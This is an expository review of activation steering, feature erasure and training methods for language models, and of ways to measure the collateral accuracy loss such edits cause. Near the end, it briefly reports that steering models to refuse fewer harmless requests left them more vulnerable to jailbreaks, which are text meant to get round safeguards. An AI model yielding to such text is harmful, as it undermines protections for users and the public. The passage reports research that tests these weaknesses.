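Auto Steer changed the behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. Prompting caused no such drop. This comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because prompting also had a much smaller effect on the behavior, raising the score by only 0.02 in the larger model. Comparing the two methods at the same behavior score would be more informative. In the smaller model, though, adding a prompt to Auto Steer produced more of the behavior and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone.

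The loss in accuracy varied greatly between requests. With Auto Steer, the smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% for "concise" but 32.2% for "humorous" and 24.7% for "educational". Accuracy tended to fall least for behaviors that the model already showed in its normal answers. Some of the loss may come from broken formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its choice in the required way. But missing marks were strongly associated with incoherent text, so formatting is unlikely to be a separate problem.

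### Pushing too hard or losing the feature

None of those 14 requests was to drop a shortcut, and knowing chemistry doesn't depend on being serious, so the lost accuracy probably comes from the size or form of the steering. When someone steers a model away from a feature it needs, this kind of damage adds to the damage from losing the feature.

Suppose a negation feature has a value of 4 in sentences with "not" and 0 in all others. Ablation sets it to 0 everywhere, a value that later layers often receive in normal use. Steering by −4 also sets it to 0 in sentences with "not", but lowers it to −4 in all others, a value that never occurs in normal use. Steering by −10 lowers it to −6 in sentences with "not" and −10 in the others. Steering by −4 already removes the ordinary signal for negation, so any further damage comes from the abnormal values. Steering only the sentences with "not" would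 leave the others unchanged, but too large a shift could still push the feature below 0.

Four checks can help to separate the two kinds of damage.

| Check | If the push is too strong | If the model needs the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the strength | Accuracy recovers while the feature is still suppressed | Accuracy recovers only as the feature returns |
| Make an equally large change in a random direction | Accuracy falls by a similar amount | Accuracy falls much less |
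| Retrain the later layers | Accuracy mostly recovers | Accuracy stays low unless other features supply the same information |
| Test on cases that don't need the feature | Accuracy falls there too | Accuracy stays the same |

Sprejer and colleagues couldn't use the first check because they tested only one strength, the tool's default. They cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues in which Claude 3 Sonnet became less coherent at extreme strengths. Weaker steering would plausibly have done less damage, but we don't know how much of the behavior would have remained.

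As a control, Marks and colleagues ablated random features, which changed profession accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Setting just any 43 or 55 features to zero would therefore not have had the same effect as ablating the ones they chose. But many autoencoder features are inactive on a given text, so ablating random ones may hardly have changed the activations. A stricter control would match the size of that change as well as the number of features.

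The last check is the most informative for the attention heads. Accuracy stayed the same on reviews with their original actors and fell on those where an inserted name had been helping, as we would expect if the model had lost the name as a clue. Veloso and Schütze's results provide similar but weaker evidence. Ablating 50 neurons in Llama clearly reduced the model's factual knowledge of gender, while the probability of nonsensical completions on StereoSet rose only from 8.5% to 9.8%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The model could apparently still tell sense from nonsense, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole factual loss. But Veloso and Schütze used only 104 StereoSet examples, and a test of unrelated knowledge would be more convincing.

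Retraining the classifier recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing gender features, but it did not prevent the loss from erasing word overlap. In Gemma, setting the gender features to zero lowered accuracy on people whose gender is typical of their profession to 77.5%, and retraining the linear classifier brought it back to 97.4% with those features still at zero. Most of the loss therefore came from a mismatch between the old classifier and the edited activations, not from missing information about profession. A mismatch can't explain the loss that Joshi and colleagues found after erasing word overlap, because they had already trained new classifiers on the edited representations.

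## Interventions that keep the feature and change when it is used

The argument "All apples are edible fruits, and all apples are fruits, so all edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Language models often call such arguments valid because the conclusion is believable, and reject valid arguments whose conclusions are absurd. Researchers call this a content effect, and people show it too.

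Believability is evidence about whether a conclusion is true. It is almost no evidence about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, except that an argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. Erasing believability from a model might therefore improve its logic but would make it worse at judging facts. The alternative is to keep the feature and change when the model relies on it.

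### Steering that depends on the argument

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They filled 24 logical forms with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to make about 16,000 arguments in which validity and plausibility vary independently. In one valid but implausible argument, the conclusion is that some apples are institutions.

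To build a steering vector, they ran each model on 2,400 training arguments and compared its average activations when it judged validity correctly and when it didn't:

$$\Delta\phi = \bar{\phi}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The intervention added $\alpha$ times this vector to the activations at the last input token, about three quarters of the way through the layers, where linear probes best decoded both validity and plausibility.

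The vector $\Delta\phi$ seems largely to move the answer between "valid" and "invalid", since negative values of $\alpha$ generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones. The best $\alpha$ was negative for some models, whereas a positive $\alpha$ would always help if $\Delta\phi$ simply led from biased to unbiased reasoning. A fixed $\alpha$ can therefore correct a model that leans towards one answer, but it had no benefit for two of the eight models.

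For those two, Valentino and colleagues use a gate to set the sign of $\alpha$ for each argument. The simpler gate, adapted from an existing method, CAST, checks whether the current activations are more similar to the average for valid or for invalid training arguments. Their own version, K-CAST, stores the activations for every training argument, finds those most similar to the current argument's, and takes a majority vote among them on whether it is valid. Each gate then sets the sign that helps with arguments of that kind.

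The table gives accuracy in percent and then the content effect, where lower is better. The content effect is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

| Model | No steering | Best fixed $\alpha$ | CAST | K-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 / 44.0 | 73.6 / 6.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 / 17.5 | No gain | 81.0 / 15.7 | 92.6 / 4.0 |
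| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 / 30.8 | 85.1 / 14.0 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 / 8.5 | 83.3 / 1.9 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3 / 7.1 | No gain | 85.9 / 4.4 | 85.3 / 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 / 5.4 | 89.9 / 1.0 | – | – |

K-CAST raised accuracy by almost 15 points in the 3B Llama model but not at all in Qwen. The content effect is an imperfect measure of bias. A model that always answered "valid" would ignore content but still have a content effect of 50, because its accuracy would differ by 100 points between valid and invalid arguments. Some of the improvement from fixed steering may therefore come from correcting a general tendency to favour one answer.

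The larger problem is that the gate estimates whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model is supposed to answer, and then pushes the model towards that estimate. It doesn't detect whether believability is relevant to the question. If the push were strong enough to determine every answer, the model's accuracy would equal the gate's. Measuring how much the steering contributes would require comparing the steered model with the gate's nearest-neighbor vote alone. When the vote is wrong, the push makes a wrong answer more likely. The vote also always produces a sign, even if the nearest stored argument is nothing like the new one.

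The gate therefore relies on labeled training arguments to detect validity, and a person has to switch the whole system on only when somebody asks about validity. If the system were on when a user asked whether a conclusion was true, the gate would still steer the model according to the argument's form.

Valentino and colleagues tested side effects only for fixed steering, on three models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ProntoQA tests deduction from several premises, and Rulebreakers contains cases where formal logic and factual knowledge disagree. A Rulebreakers argument might be: "Ann is in Paris or in France. She isn't in France. So she is in Paris." The form is valid, but anyone who knows that Paris is in France should reject the conclusion.

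| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, English | 24.3 → 24.8 | 19.0 → 20.6 | 14.6 → 15.2 |
| ProntoQA accuracy | 49.6 → 53.6 | 62.2 → 52.2 | 53.6 → 56.4 |
| Rulebreakers accuracy | 40.2 → 38.6 | 92.0 → 85.6 | 88.2 → 88.2 |

Rulebreakers is the most relevant of these tests because it checks whether the model can still use content where content matters. Qwen's score did not drop, while Gemma's fell by 6.4 points. Gemma lost more than that on ProntoQA and also became worse at predicting English, Chinese and German text, so general disruption probably explains much of its loss. Steering still worked when the instructions were reworded, although the best $\alpha$ changed somewhat. These results are encouraging for fixed steering in two of the three models, but the gated version was not tested outside syllogisms.

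### Balanced training data

A developer can also try to teach the model when a feature matters by balancing the training data so that the feature alone no longer predicts the label. According to Joshi and colleagues, a model may rely too heavily on a necessary feature such as "not" because the feature is correlated with the label in training, or because the model has not learned how it combines with other words, as in a double negative. Balancing removes the correlation and gives rare combinations more weight.

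Suppose that of 100 training pairs with "not", 70 are contradictions, 20 are neutral and 10 are entailments. Keeping only ten of each raises the share of entailments from a tenth to a third, but it discards 70 correctly labeled pairs. The model also learns no default answer for sentences it can't work out, as Schwartz and Stanovsky warned.

The feature stays in the representation, as Joshi and colleagues' compression scores showed for word overlap. After balancing, a linear probe's accuracy at detecting overlap in RoBERTa-large rose from 90.5% to 91.5%. Probe accuracy is a less sensitive measure than compression, however. For the exclamation marks it fell only from 100% to 97.7%, although balancing had made them much harder to extract from the representation.

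Balancing the training data requires someone to name the feature and sort the examples by it, but not to describe the contexts in which it should be used. The method adds no separate gate that could fail when the model is in use. The model's mistakes come from combinations it never learned, which is probably why RoBERTa-large did poorly on low-overlap pairs after training on balanced high-overlap ones. Joshi and colleagues suggest collecting more examples of the rare patterns or using larger models.

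They also see promise in guiding a large model with instructions or a few examples in the prompt. However, examples do not reliably fix content effects. Adding four examples lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the syllogisms from 78.3% to 40.6%.

### Naming the feature in the prompt

*Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) trains a model to follow instructions about which features to use. In this method, called focus instruction tuning, a prompt contains the task and a request to focus on one feature, ignore another, or both. The model is trained to give the true label when told to focus on the feature that determines it, and to give the label that went with the shortcut in the training data when told to focus on the shortcut.

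In one task, for example, a text's genre predicts the inference label. The model should ignore genre when instructed to focus on the relation between the two sentences, and answer from genre when instructed to focus on that, even if this gives the wrong label for the sentence pair. Training on both instructions requires the model to keep both features and learn to switch between them.

When told to use the sentences, the trained models gave the required answer more than 80% of the time on genres they hadn't seen in training. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, the method also worked for some kinds of social bias that were left out of the training instructions. Scores on general knowledge and on following ordinary instructions changed little.

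Here the user judges from context when the model should use the feature. This makes the method flexible, but the user may not know what the feature does. A user who has read that negation is a shortcut might ask the model to ignore it, and a model that obeyed would misread every sentence in which "not" changes the claim. The developer also needs training data with the shortcut already labeled.

The method had trouble with features that overlap, as they do in HANS, the test of misleading word overlap. This is expected because a model told to ignore shared words still has to compare those words to determine who did what to whom. Genre is much easier to ignore, so success on new genres is good evidence about changing the value of a separable feature, but weaker evidence about features that form part of the answer.

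### One control for context and prior knowledge

Sometimes the choice is between the text in the prompt and what the model learned in training. If someone gives a model an opinion article and asks for its main argument, the model should rely on the article. If the next question is what critics might say, it should draw more on its training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate its search for a single internal control over the choice.

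They gave models a false context, such as a statement that Paris is in England, along with a question and an instruction to follow or ignore the context. The right answer to "Where is Paris?" is England if the instruction is to follow the context and France if it is to ignore it. They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers properly under both instructions, so a model that always trusted the context would score zero.

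After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the task, they searched for a direction $u$ of length 1 that carried the instruction. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, copied the component along $u$ from one run into the other, and adjusted $u$ until this single change made the answer switch. They could then delete the instruction from the prompt and set the component themselves:

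$$h' = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u.$$

The first term removes the current value along $u$, and the second replaces it with a chosen value $c$. The experiments used $c = 6$ to make the model follow the context and $c = -6$ to make it follow prior knowledge. Unlike erasure, this edit leaves both answers available. It is applied after layer 16, and the model mostly retrieves the answer from the context after layer 24, so the edit appears to affect which answer later layers retrieve.

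Pair accuracy was 83% with the control and no written instruction, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked in the version of the model without the extra fine-tuning, where pair accuracy was 73%, well above the accuracy with instructions. In the base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, it failed completely without examples but did better than written instructions once the prompt contained ten examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

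The control also transferred to questions that need an extra reasoning step and to arithmetic with altered facts. But the models generally followed the context better when they could copy the answer from it. For example, a model asked for (5 + 1)/2 can copy the answer if the context includes (5 + 1)/2 = 7, but it has to calculate 8/2 if the context includes only 5 + 1 = 8.

Someone still has to choose $c$. If the context is a news report about an election held after the model's training, a model with $c$ set to prior knowledge may name the previous president. Setting $c$ to context makes the model repeat any falsehoods in the document. Minder and colleagues leave automatic selection of $c$ to future work. The contexts they use also directly contradict the model's knowledge, while answering a question about an opinion article usually requires both the article and prior knowledge.

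### Training a model to disregard a difference

Developers can also decide when a model should use a feature before anyone uses the model, by giving it examples of changes that should not affect its answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for race and gender. For open-ended text, it requires only that the substance and tone stay the same, so names and pronouns may differ.

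They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or white person, or a woman or man. Each pair has one of three labels:

- **Invariant** (1,737 pairs): the answers should match, as for cooking instructions.
- **Dependent** (379 pairs): a correct answer needs the difference, as for a list of notable female or male filmmakers.
- **Agnostic** (466 pairs): either treatment is reasonable, as for advice before a blind date.

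OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. It labeled positively framed requests invariant by default and used the dependent label only when there was specific content that should differ, so doubtful cases are unlikely to be labeled dependent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the problem worse. In the version Demir and colleagues used, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training favors the answers that score above the average of the 16. When the researchers gave the reward model identical answers under both versions of a prompt, it scored them about 0.24 higher if the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This constant preference doesn't affect training, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored higher with the version of the prompt they had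 been written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, so training rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.

One countermeasure is to average an answer's scores under both prompts. But an answer with scores of 10 and 2 then beats one with scores of 5 and 5, although the first depends much more on the group. The most successful version penalizes the gap itself. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them, and $r$ the reward. The function $\tau$ swaps the demographic words in an answer, so that "she" becomes "he". The penalty is

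$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

The first term compares the scores of answers written for a woman with those of answers written for a man and reworded for a woman. Both scores use the same prompt, so a general preference for one prompt cancels out. The second term makes the same comparison with the genders swapped.

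Suppose a health question is wrongly labeled invariant when the right advice differs by sex. Under the formula, each answer would be correct for its own patient but score badly after the patient's sex is swapped, so training would push the model to make the two answers more alike.

On held-out invariant pairs, three language-model judges rated this version best, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. The judges' chance-corrected agreement was only fair, though averaging over many answers reduces the noise. A simpler method that matched the model's next-word probabilities did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse in open-ended answers. When a Black user asked about long-term savings, a model trained with the simpler method recommended Black-led institutions and community programs, while it gave the white user general advice.

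Results outside the training material are less favorable. On DiscrimEval, which tests whether race or gender changes yes-or-no decisions, every method ended with a larger gap than the model had before reinforcement learning. That earlier model was nearly invariant but not very helpful. The training also covers only one comparison for race and one for gender, and $\tau$ leaves names unchanged, so it can't correct for a name that suggests a person's group.

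Demir and colleagues then added dependent prompts to the training data and applied the penalty only to invariant pairs. The judges' ratings of dependent answers stayed close to those of the starting model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered them. But on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer requires treating groups differently, the model trained with the penalty got fewer right than the model trained without it. Learning to disregard race and gender in some prompts had apparently made it less likely to use them in others.

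## How to specify and measure collateral loss

Tests of equal treatment could not have revealed that loss. Demir and colleagues found it because they also tested questions where the correct answer requires treating groups differently. To decide whether an edit is worth making, a developer needs to know how it changes accuracy in each kind of context and how often each kind occurs.

### A loss weighted by context

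Let $q_c$ be the share of a model's use that falls in context $c$, and let $e_c$ and $e_c'$ be its error rates there before and after an edit. The net loss from the edit is

$$L = \sum_c q_c\,(e_c' - e_c).$$

This formula is a synthesis, not a measure from the literature. A positive $L$ means that the edit causes more errors than it prevents.

The sum needs to cover at least three kinds of context. A feature is valid where its usual link to the label gives the right answer, misleading where that link gives the wrong answer, and irrelevant where the answer doesn't depend on the feature. For example, "not" as a sign of contradiction is valid in the differential pair, misleading in the pair about emergency housing, and irrelevant in a chemistry question. The figures in this example are invented.

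| Context | Share of use | Change in accuracy (points) | Contribution to $L$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 60% | −8 | +4.8 |
| Misleading | 10% | +30 | −3.0 |
| Irrelevant | 30% | −1 | +0.3 |
| All use | 100% | −2.1 | +2.1 |

The edit lowers accuracy in use by 2.1 points, which is a collateral loss of 5.1 points minus the 3.0 points gained by correcting errors in misleading contexts. Accuracy would rise by 11 points on a test split evenly between valid and misleading cases, and by 30 points on an inverted test with only misleading cases. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the result depends on how common misleading cases are. If the other two kinds of case kept their two-to-one ratio, the edit would raise overall accuracy once misleading cases exceeded about 16% of use.

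The same arithmetic works on published results. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the attention heads that responded to actors' names, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 points on reviews with a matching name, rose by 24.4 points on those with a misleading one, and hardly changed on the rest. Their edit therefore improves overall accuracy if misleading names are at least about half as common as matching ones.

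Whoever sorts the test cases into contexts should do so without looking at the model's answers. If "misleading" cases were defined as those the original model got wrong, almost any change to the model would appear to improve its results on them.

The estimate also needs enough valid cases. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 examples from each kind of context. The edit breaks 10% of the answers and fixes 2% in valid contexts, breaks 3% and fixes 33% in misleading ones, and breaks 3% and fixes 2% in irrelevant ones. If the shares of use are known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for $L$ runs from about 0.7 to 3.5 points. About 85% of the variance comes from the valid contexts, because they have the largest weight. Tests designed to expose shortcuts usually concentrate on misleading cases, so they add little information about the valid ones.

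### Collateral damage in activation space

Estimating $L$ takes labeled examples from every context. It is cheaper to measure how far an edit moves a model's activations, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. Let $h$ be an activation vector before steering and $x$ the vector afterward, both rescaled to length 1. If $f$ is the direction of some feature other than the target, then $f^\top(x-h)$ is the change along that direction. They define collateral damage as the expected square of this change over all such directions:

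$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top(x-h))^2\big] = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top].$$

The weighting matrix $\Sigma$ determines how much collateral loss each movement causes. If the feature directions are spread evenly, the loss depends only on the length of the movement. In a real model, features cluster, so moving towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once.

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the matrix from activations on ordinary text as the average of $hh^\top$. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries whose average squares are 0.9 and 0.1. Moving the first entry by 0.2 then produces a collateral loss of 0.036, compared with 0.004 for moving the second by the same amount.

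To check the measure, they applied two steering methods at various strengths to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. On each of six benchmarks, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9. This is a good result for a measure that uses no labels, but it comes from one model. Stronger steering also tends to both increase damage and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the measure can rank two different edits of similar strength.

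The measure has a more basic gap when a feature is valid only in some contexts. It covers only non-target directions, so if the target is negation, losing the negation word's effect in the differential pair doesn't count as damage.

Estimating the matrix from general text can also underweight rare features. A feature with a value of 4 in 1% of texts and 0 elsewhere has an average square of 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a feature with a value of 1 in half of all texts and 0 elsewhere. The matrix would give the common feature about three times as much weight, even if the rare one decided the answer whenever it occurred. A developer who wants to protect a rare feature would probably need one of the other choices Nguyen and colleagues allow, such as estimating the matrix from text for a particular task or giving chosen features more weight.

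### Containment and stability

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measure the damage in terms of the next word a language model predicts. They divide each activation vector $H$ into $H_\parallel$, the concept part that an erasure method would remove, and $H_\perp$, the part it would leave. For a concept $C$, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, they ask how much each part reveals about the next word, $X$, beyond what the value of $C$ reveals.

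Containment is high if the removed part reveals little else about the next word. Stability is high if the remaining part still reveals nearly everything else. As ratios, they are

$$\text{containment} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{I}(X; H_\parallel \mid C)}{I(X; H \mid C)}, \qquad \text{stability} = \frac{\tilde{I}(X; H_\perp \mid C)}{I(X; H \mid C)}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The tilde means that the calculation pairs the concept part of one text with the remaining part of another, as if the two parts were independent.

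This pairing keeps correlated features from distorting the result. In one of Guerner and colleagues' examples, the verb is the singular "go" in 70% of cases and the plural "walk" in the other 30%. Even after exactly the right direction for number is erased, the choice of verb still reveals whether it is singular or plural. The remaining activations therefore contain 0.88 bits of information about number, and an ordinary test would indicate that the erasure had failed. Reducing this figure to zero would also require erasing the difference between going and walking. Once the two parts are independent, the choice of verb no longer reveals its number.

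Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to remove a single direction for each concept. The erasure column shows the share of each concept's information that LEACE removed, calculated on the recombined vectors.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French grammatical gender, GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
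| Average, including sentiment concepts | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Stability can exceed 1 because its numerator uses recombined vectors and its denominator uses the original ones. For verb number, removing the direction did almost no damage to other information. Stability was lower for the sentiment concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and fell to 0.60 in one case. The average containment of 0.77 means that a single removed direction carried about 23% as much information about the next word, excluding information about the concept, as the whole vector did.

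Stability is meaningful only alongside erasure, since an edit that removes nothing has perfect stability. Both ratios hold the concept's value fixed, so they don't count the loss of the concept itself. After "The kids", a model has to know that the subject is plural to choose "walk" over "walks". An eraser could make that choice impossible and still score 1 on both ratios. The ratios therefore measure damage to other information, and the valid uses of the erased concept need a separate test. Guerner and colleagues also found that optimizing the ratios directly takes too much computation, so the ratios can be used to evaluate an eraser but not to train one.

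### Specificity tests

Behavioral tests can cover some of what these measures leave out. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only what it is meant to change, and they test this at three levels. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity means preserving behavior closely related to the target, and robust specificity means preserving that related behavior even when the inputs change.

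One experiment steered models to trust a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The related behavior was answering from memory when there was no passage. The robust test added a passage on a similar subject that didn't answer the question. For example, a model asked who won the 1994 college basketball championship might see a sentence about the 1996 winner.

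Five steering methods were tested. The results below are for the one that adds the difference between average activations for desired and undesired answers. They show the percentage of answers that were correct before and after steering.

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
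| Llama 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Accuracy without a passage mostly held, as did general knowledge and arithmetic. With a distracting passage, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points across all the models and methods, even though the training data included questions to be answered from memory. The models had apparently learned to rely on the passage whether or not it was relevant. Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but their safety score fell by 5 to 30 points when the request came with a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safeguards.

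In the weighted formula, a passage in the prompt is valid when it answers the question and misleading when it distracts. Prompts without a passage are the irrelevant case. For Llama 8B, steering raised accuracy by 17 points in the valid case and lowered it by 21 in the misleading case. Across these two cases, it would therefore produce a net gain in accuracy only if passages that correct the model's memory were more than about 1.2 times as common as distracting ones. The specificity tests provide the changes in accuracy for such a calculation, but not how often each case occurs in use.

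Larger test suites have the same limitation. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models using 15 measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. They subtract each edited model's score from the unedited model's score on the same prompts, so a positive difference means harm. Their summary score averages eleven of these differences with equal weight. No activation-steering method expressed the intended concept more strongly than their main prompting baseline without a worse summary score. They also tried other weightings, but a developer whose users rarely ask for mathematics would need weights based on that use.

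Two measures of how models treat social groups come closer to separating the contexts. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tests whether a model recognizes legitimate differences between groups. Existing debiasing methods lowered this score in nearly every case, sometimes by reversing correct answers. A second score measures whether the model can tell when group membership matters. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), the benchmark contains some cases that warrant different treatment and others that require equal treatment. A model scores 1 if it distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it can't distinguish them at all. An edit that made a model ignore gender everywhere would do badly on these measures, even if it did well on an ordinary bias test.

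### Predicting side effects before an edit

No test suite covers every behavior, so it would help to know in advance which behaviors to test. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how steering one behavior affects others, using 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and concision, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each behavior. Between a third and a half of the tested behavior pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

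Developers often use the cosine similarity between two steering directions to judge whether one will affect the other. In these data, it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

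Singh's entanglement measure is also a cosine, so it may have the same problem. The variance formula for erasure avoids this problem because it covers only the edited layer.

Ong and colleagues' forecast takes the later layers into account. From ordinary, unsteered text, they train a linear map $W$ that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also train a probe $r_j$ at the later layer to detect behavior $j$. If $v_i$ is the steering direction for behavior $i$, the predicted effect on $j$ is

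$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ generally changes the result, so the forecast can represent effects that differ by direction. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at predicting sizes, and knowing only which behaviors tend to react to steering identified the largest effects better. Across whole profiles of side effects, the rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measured data agreed at about 0.8 to 0.9. The forecast can help decide what to test first, but it's too inaccurate to replace the tests.

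Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks a similar question about individual autoencoder features and measures two outcomes. The first is also called stability, but here it means that steering a feature changes the model's outputs in a consistent direction across texts. The second, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a threshold. Duan divides this number by the size of the change in the outputs, so that weak steering doesn't appear to have few side effects merely because it barely changes the outputs.

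The predictions use statistics available without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbors. Duan ranked features by how cleanly they should steer, then compared the top and bottom groups on new text. In GPT-2 small, the top group was better on both stability and collateral spread. In Pythia-70M it was better only on stability, and in Llama-3.1-8B only on collateral spread (0.209 against 0.281). In Gemma-2-2B it was slightly better on collateral spread, though this may partly reflect a difference in the size of the steering effects. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a developer can't assume that a rule from one model works in another.

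Both forecasts predict changes in behavior or activations, but not whether those changes are errors. For example, disclosing uncertainty more often is an improvement when a model doesn't know the answer but a nuisance when it does. So the developer still has to test the predicted changes in the contexts where they matter.

### What to state when reporting an edit

To interpret a reported loss, a reader needs to know at least which feature the developer removed, how they identified it, and how they removed it. "Negation" could mean a list of words, a probe's direction or an autoencoder feature, and these can cover different cases, as the gap in UNMASK's word list showed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that INLP is less selective than LEACE, so a reader who doesn't know which method was used can't tell whether a loss comes from removing the concept or from imprecise removal.

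The developer should describe the contexts, say who sorted the cases into them, and estimate how often each context occurs in use. In the invented example, the same edit causes a loss of 2.1 points or a gain of 11, depending only on the mix of cases. If nobody knows how often each context occurs, the developer can still publish the change in each one and let readers apply their own frequencies.

The main comparison should be with the unedited model on the same inputs, because differences between test sets would otherwise look like effects of the edit. A second comparison, with a model that is prompted or trained on balanced data instead of edited, shows whether a less harmful method could have achieved the same result.

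Readers also need to know whether the developer froze or retrained the later layers, because retraining can recover some of the lost accuracy and, by the refitting theorem, remove differences between erasers.

The strength of the edit affects both the benefit and the harm. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), increasing the strength of steering towards the concept "evil" lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Results at several strengths let readers compare two methods at settings that change the target by the same amount.

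A random-direction control shows how much of the effect would follow from any disturbance of the same size. Experiments disagree about how harmless random directions are:

- *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend in how often models declined to answer as the random push grew stronger, based on a single run.
- In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the study's measure of social content by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The intended directions had much larger effects, but part of any change measured against the unsteered model could have come from the disturbance itself.

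A single random direction may be unrepresentative, so using several is better. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each the same length as the steering vector, and its main results hardly varied between them.

However, vectors of equal length don't always cause equal disturbance. By Nguyen and colleagues' measure, a random direction may do less damage than a steering vector of the same length if the steering vector points where activations normally vary a lot. Yang and colleagues instead make a control vector by splitting the training examples at random and taking the difference between the two averages. The resulting direction no longer represents the concept but still reflects how the activations vary, so it is probably a fairer comparison if its length also matches.

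Results should be reported separately for each affected group, including groups that the edit did not target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of social bias can make others worse, and that the effects are often asymmetric. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) has a suitable design for detecting this because it measures nine sensitive attributes before and after training that targets only gender bias. Separate results are useful even when other biases do not change, because an average loss of 2.1 points could mean that every user loses 2.1 points, or that a tenth of users lose 21 and the rest lose nothing.
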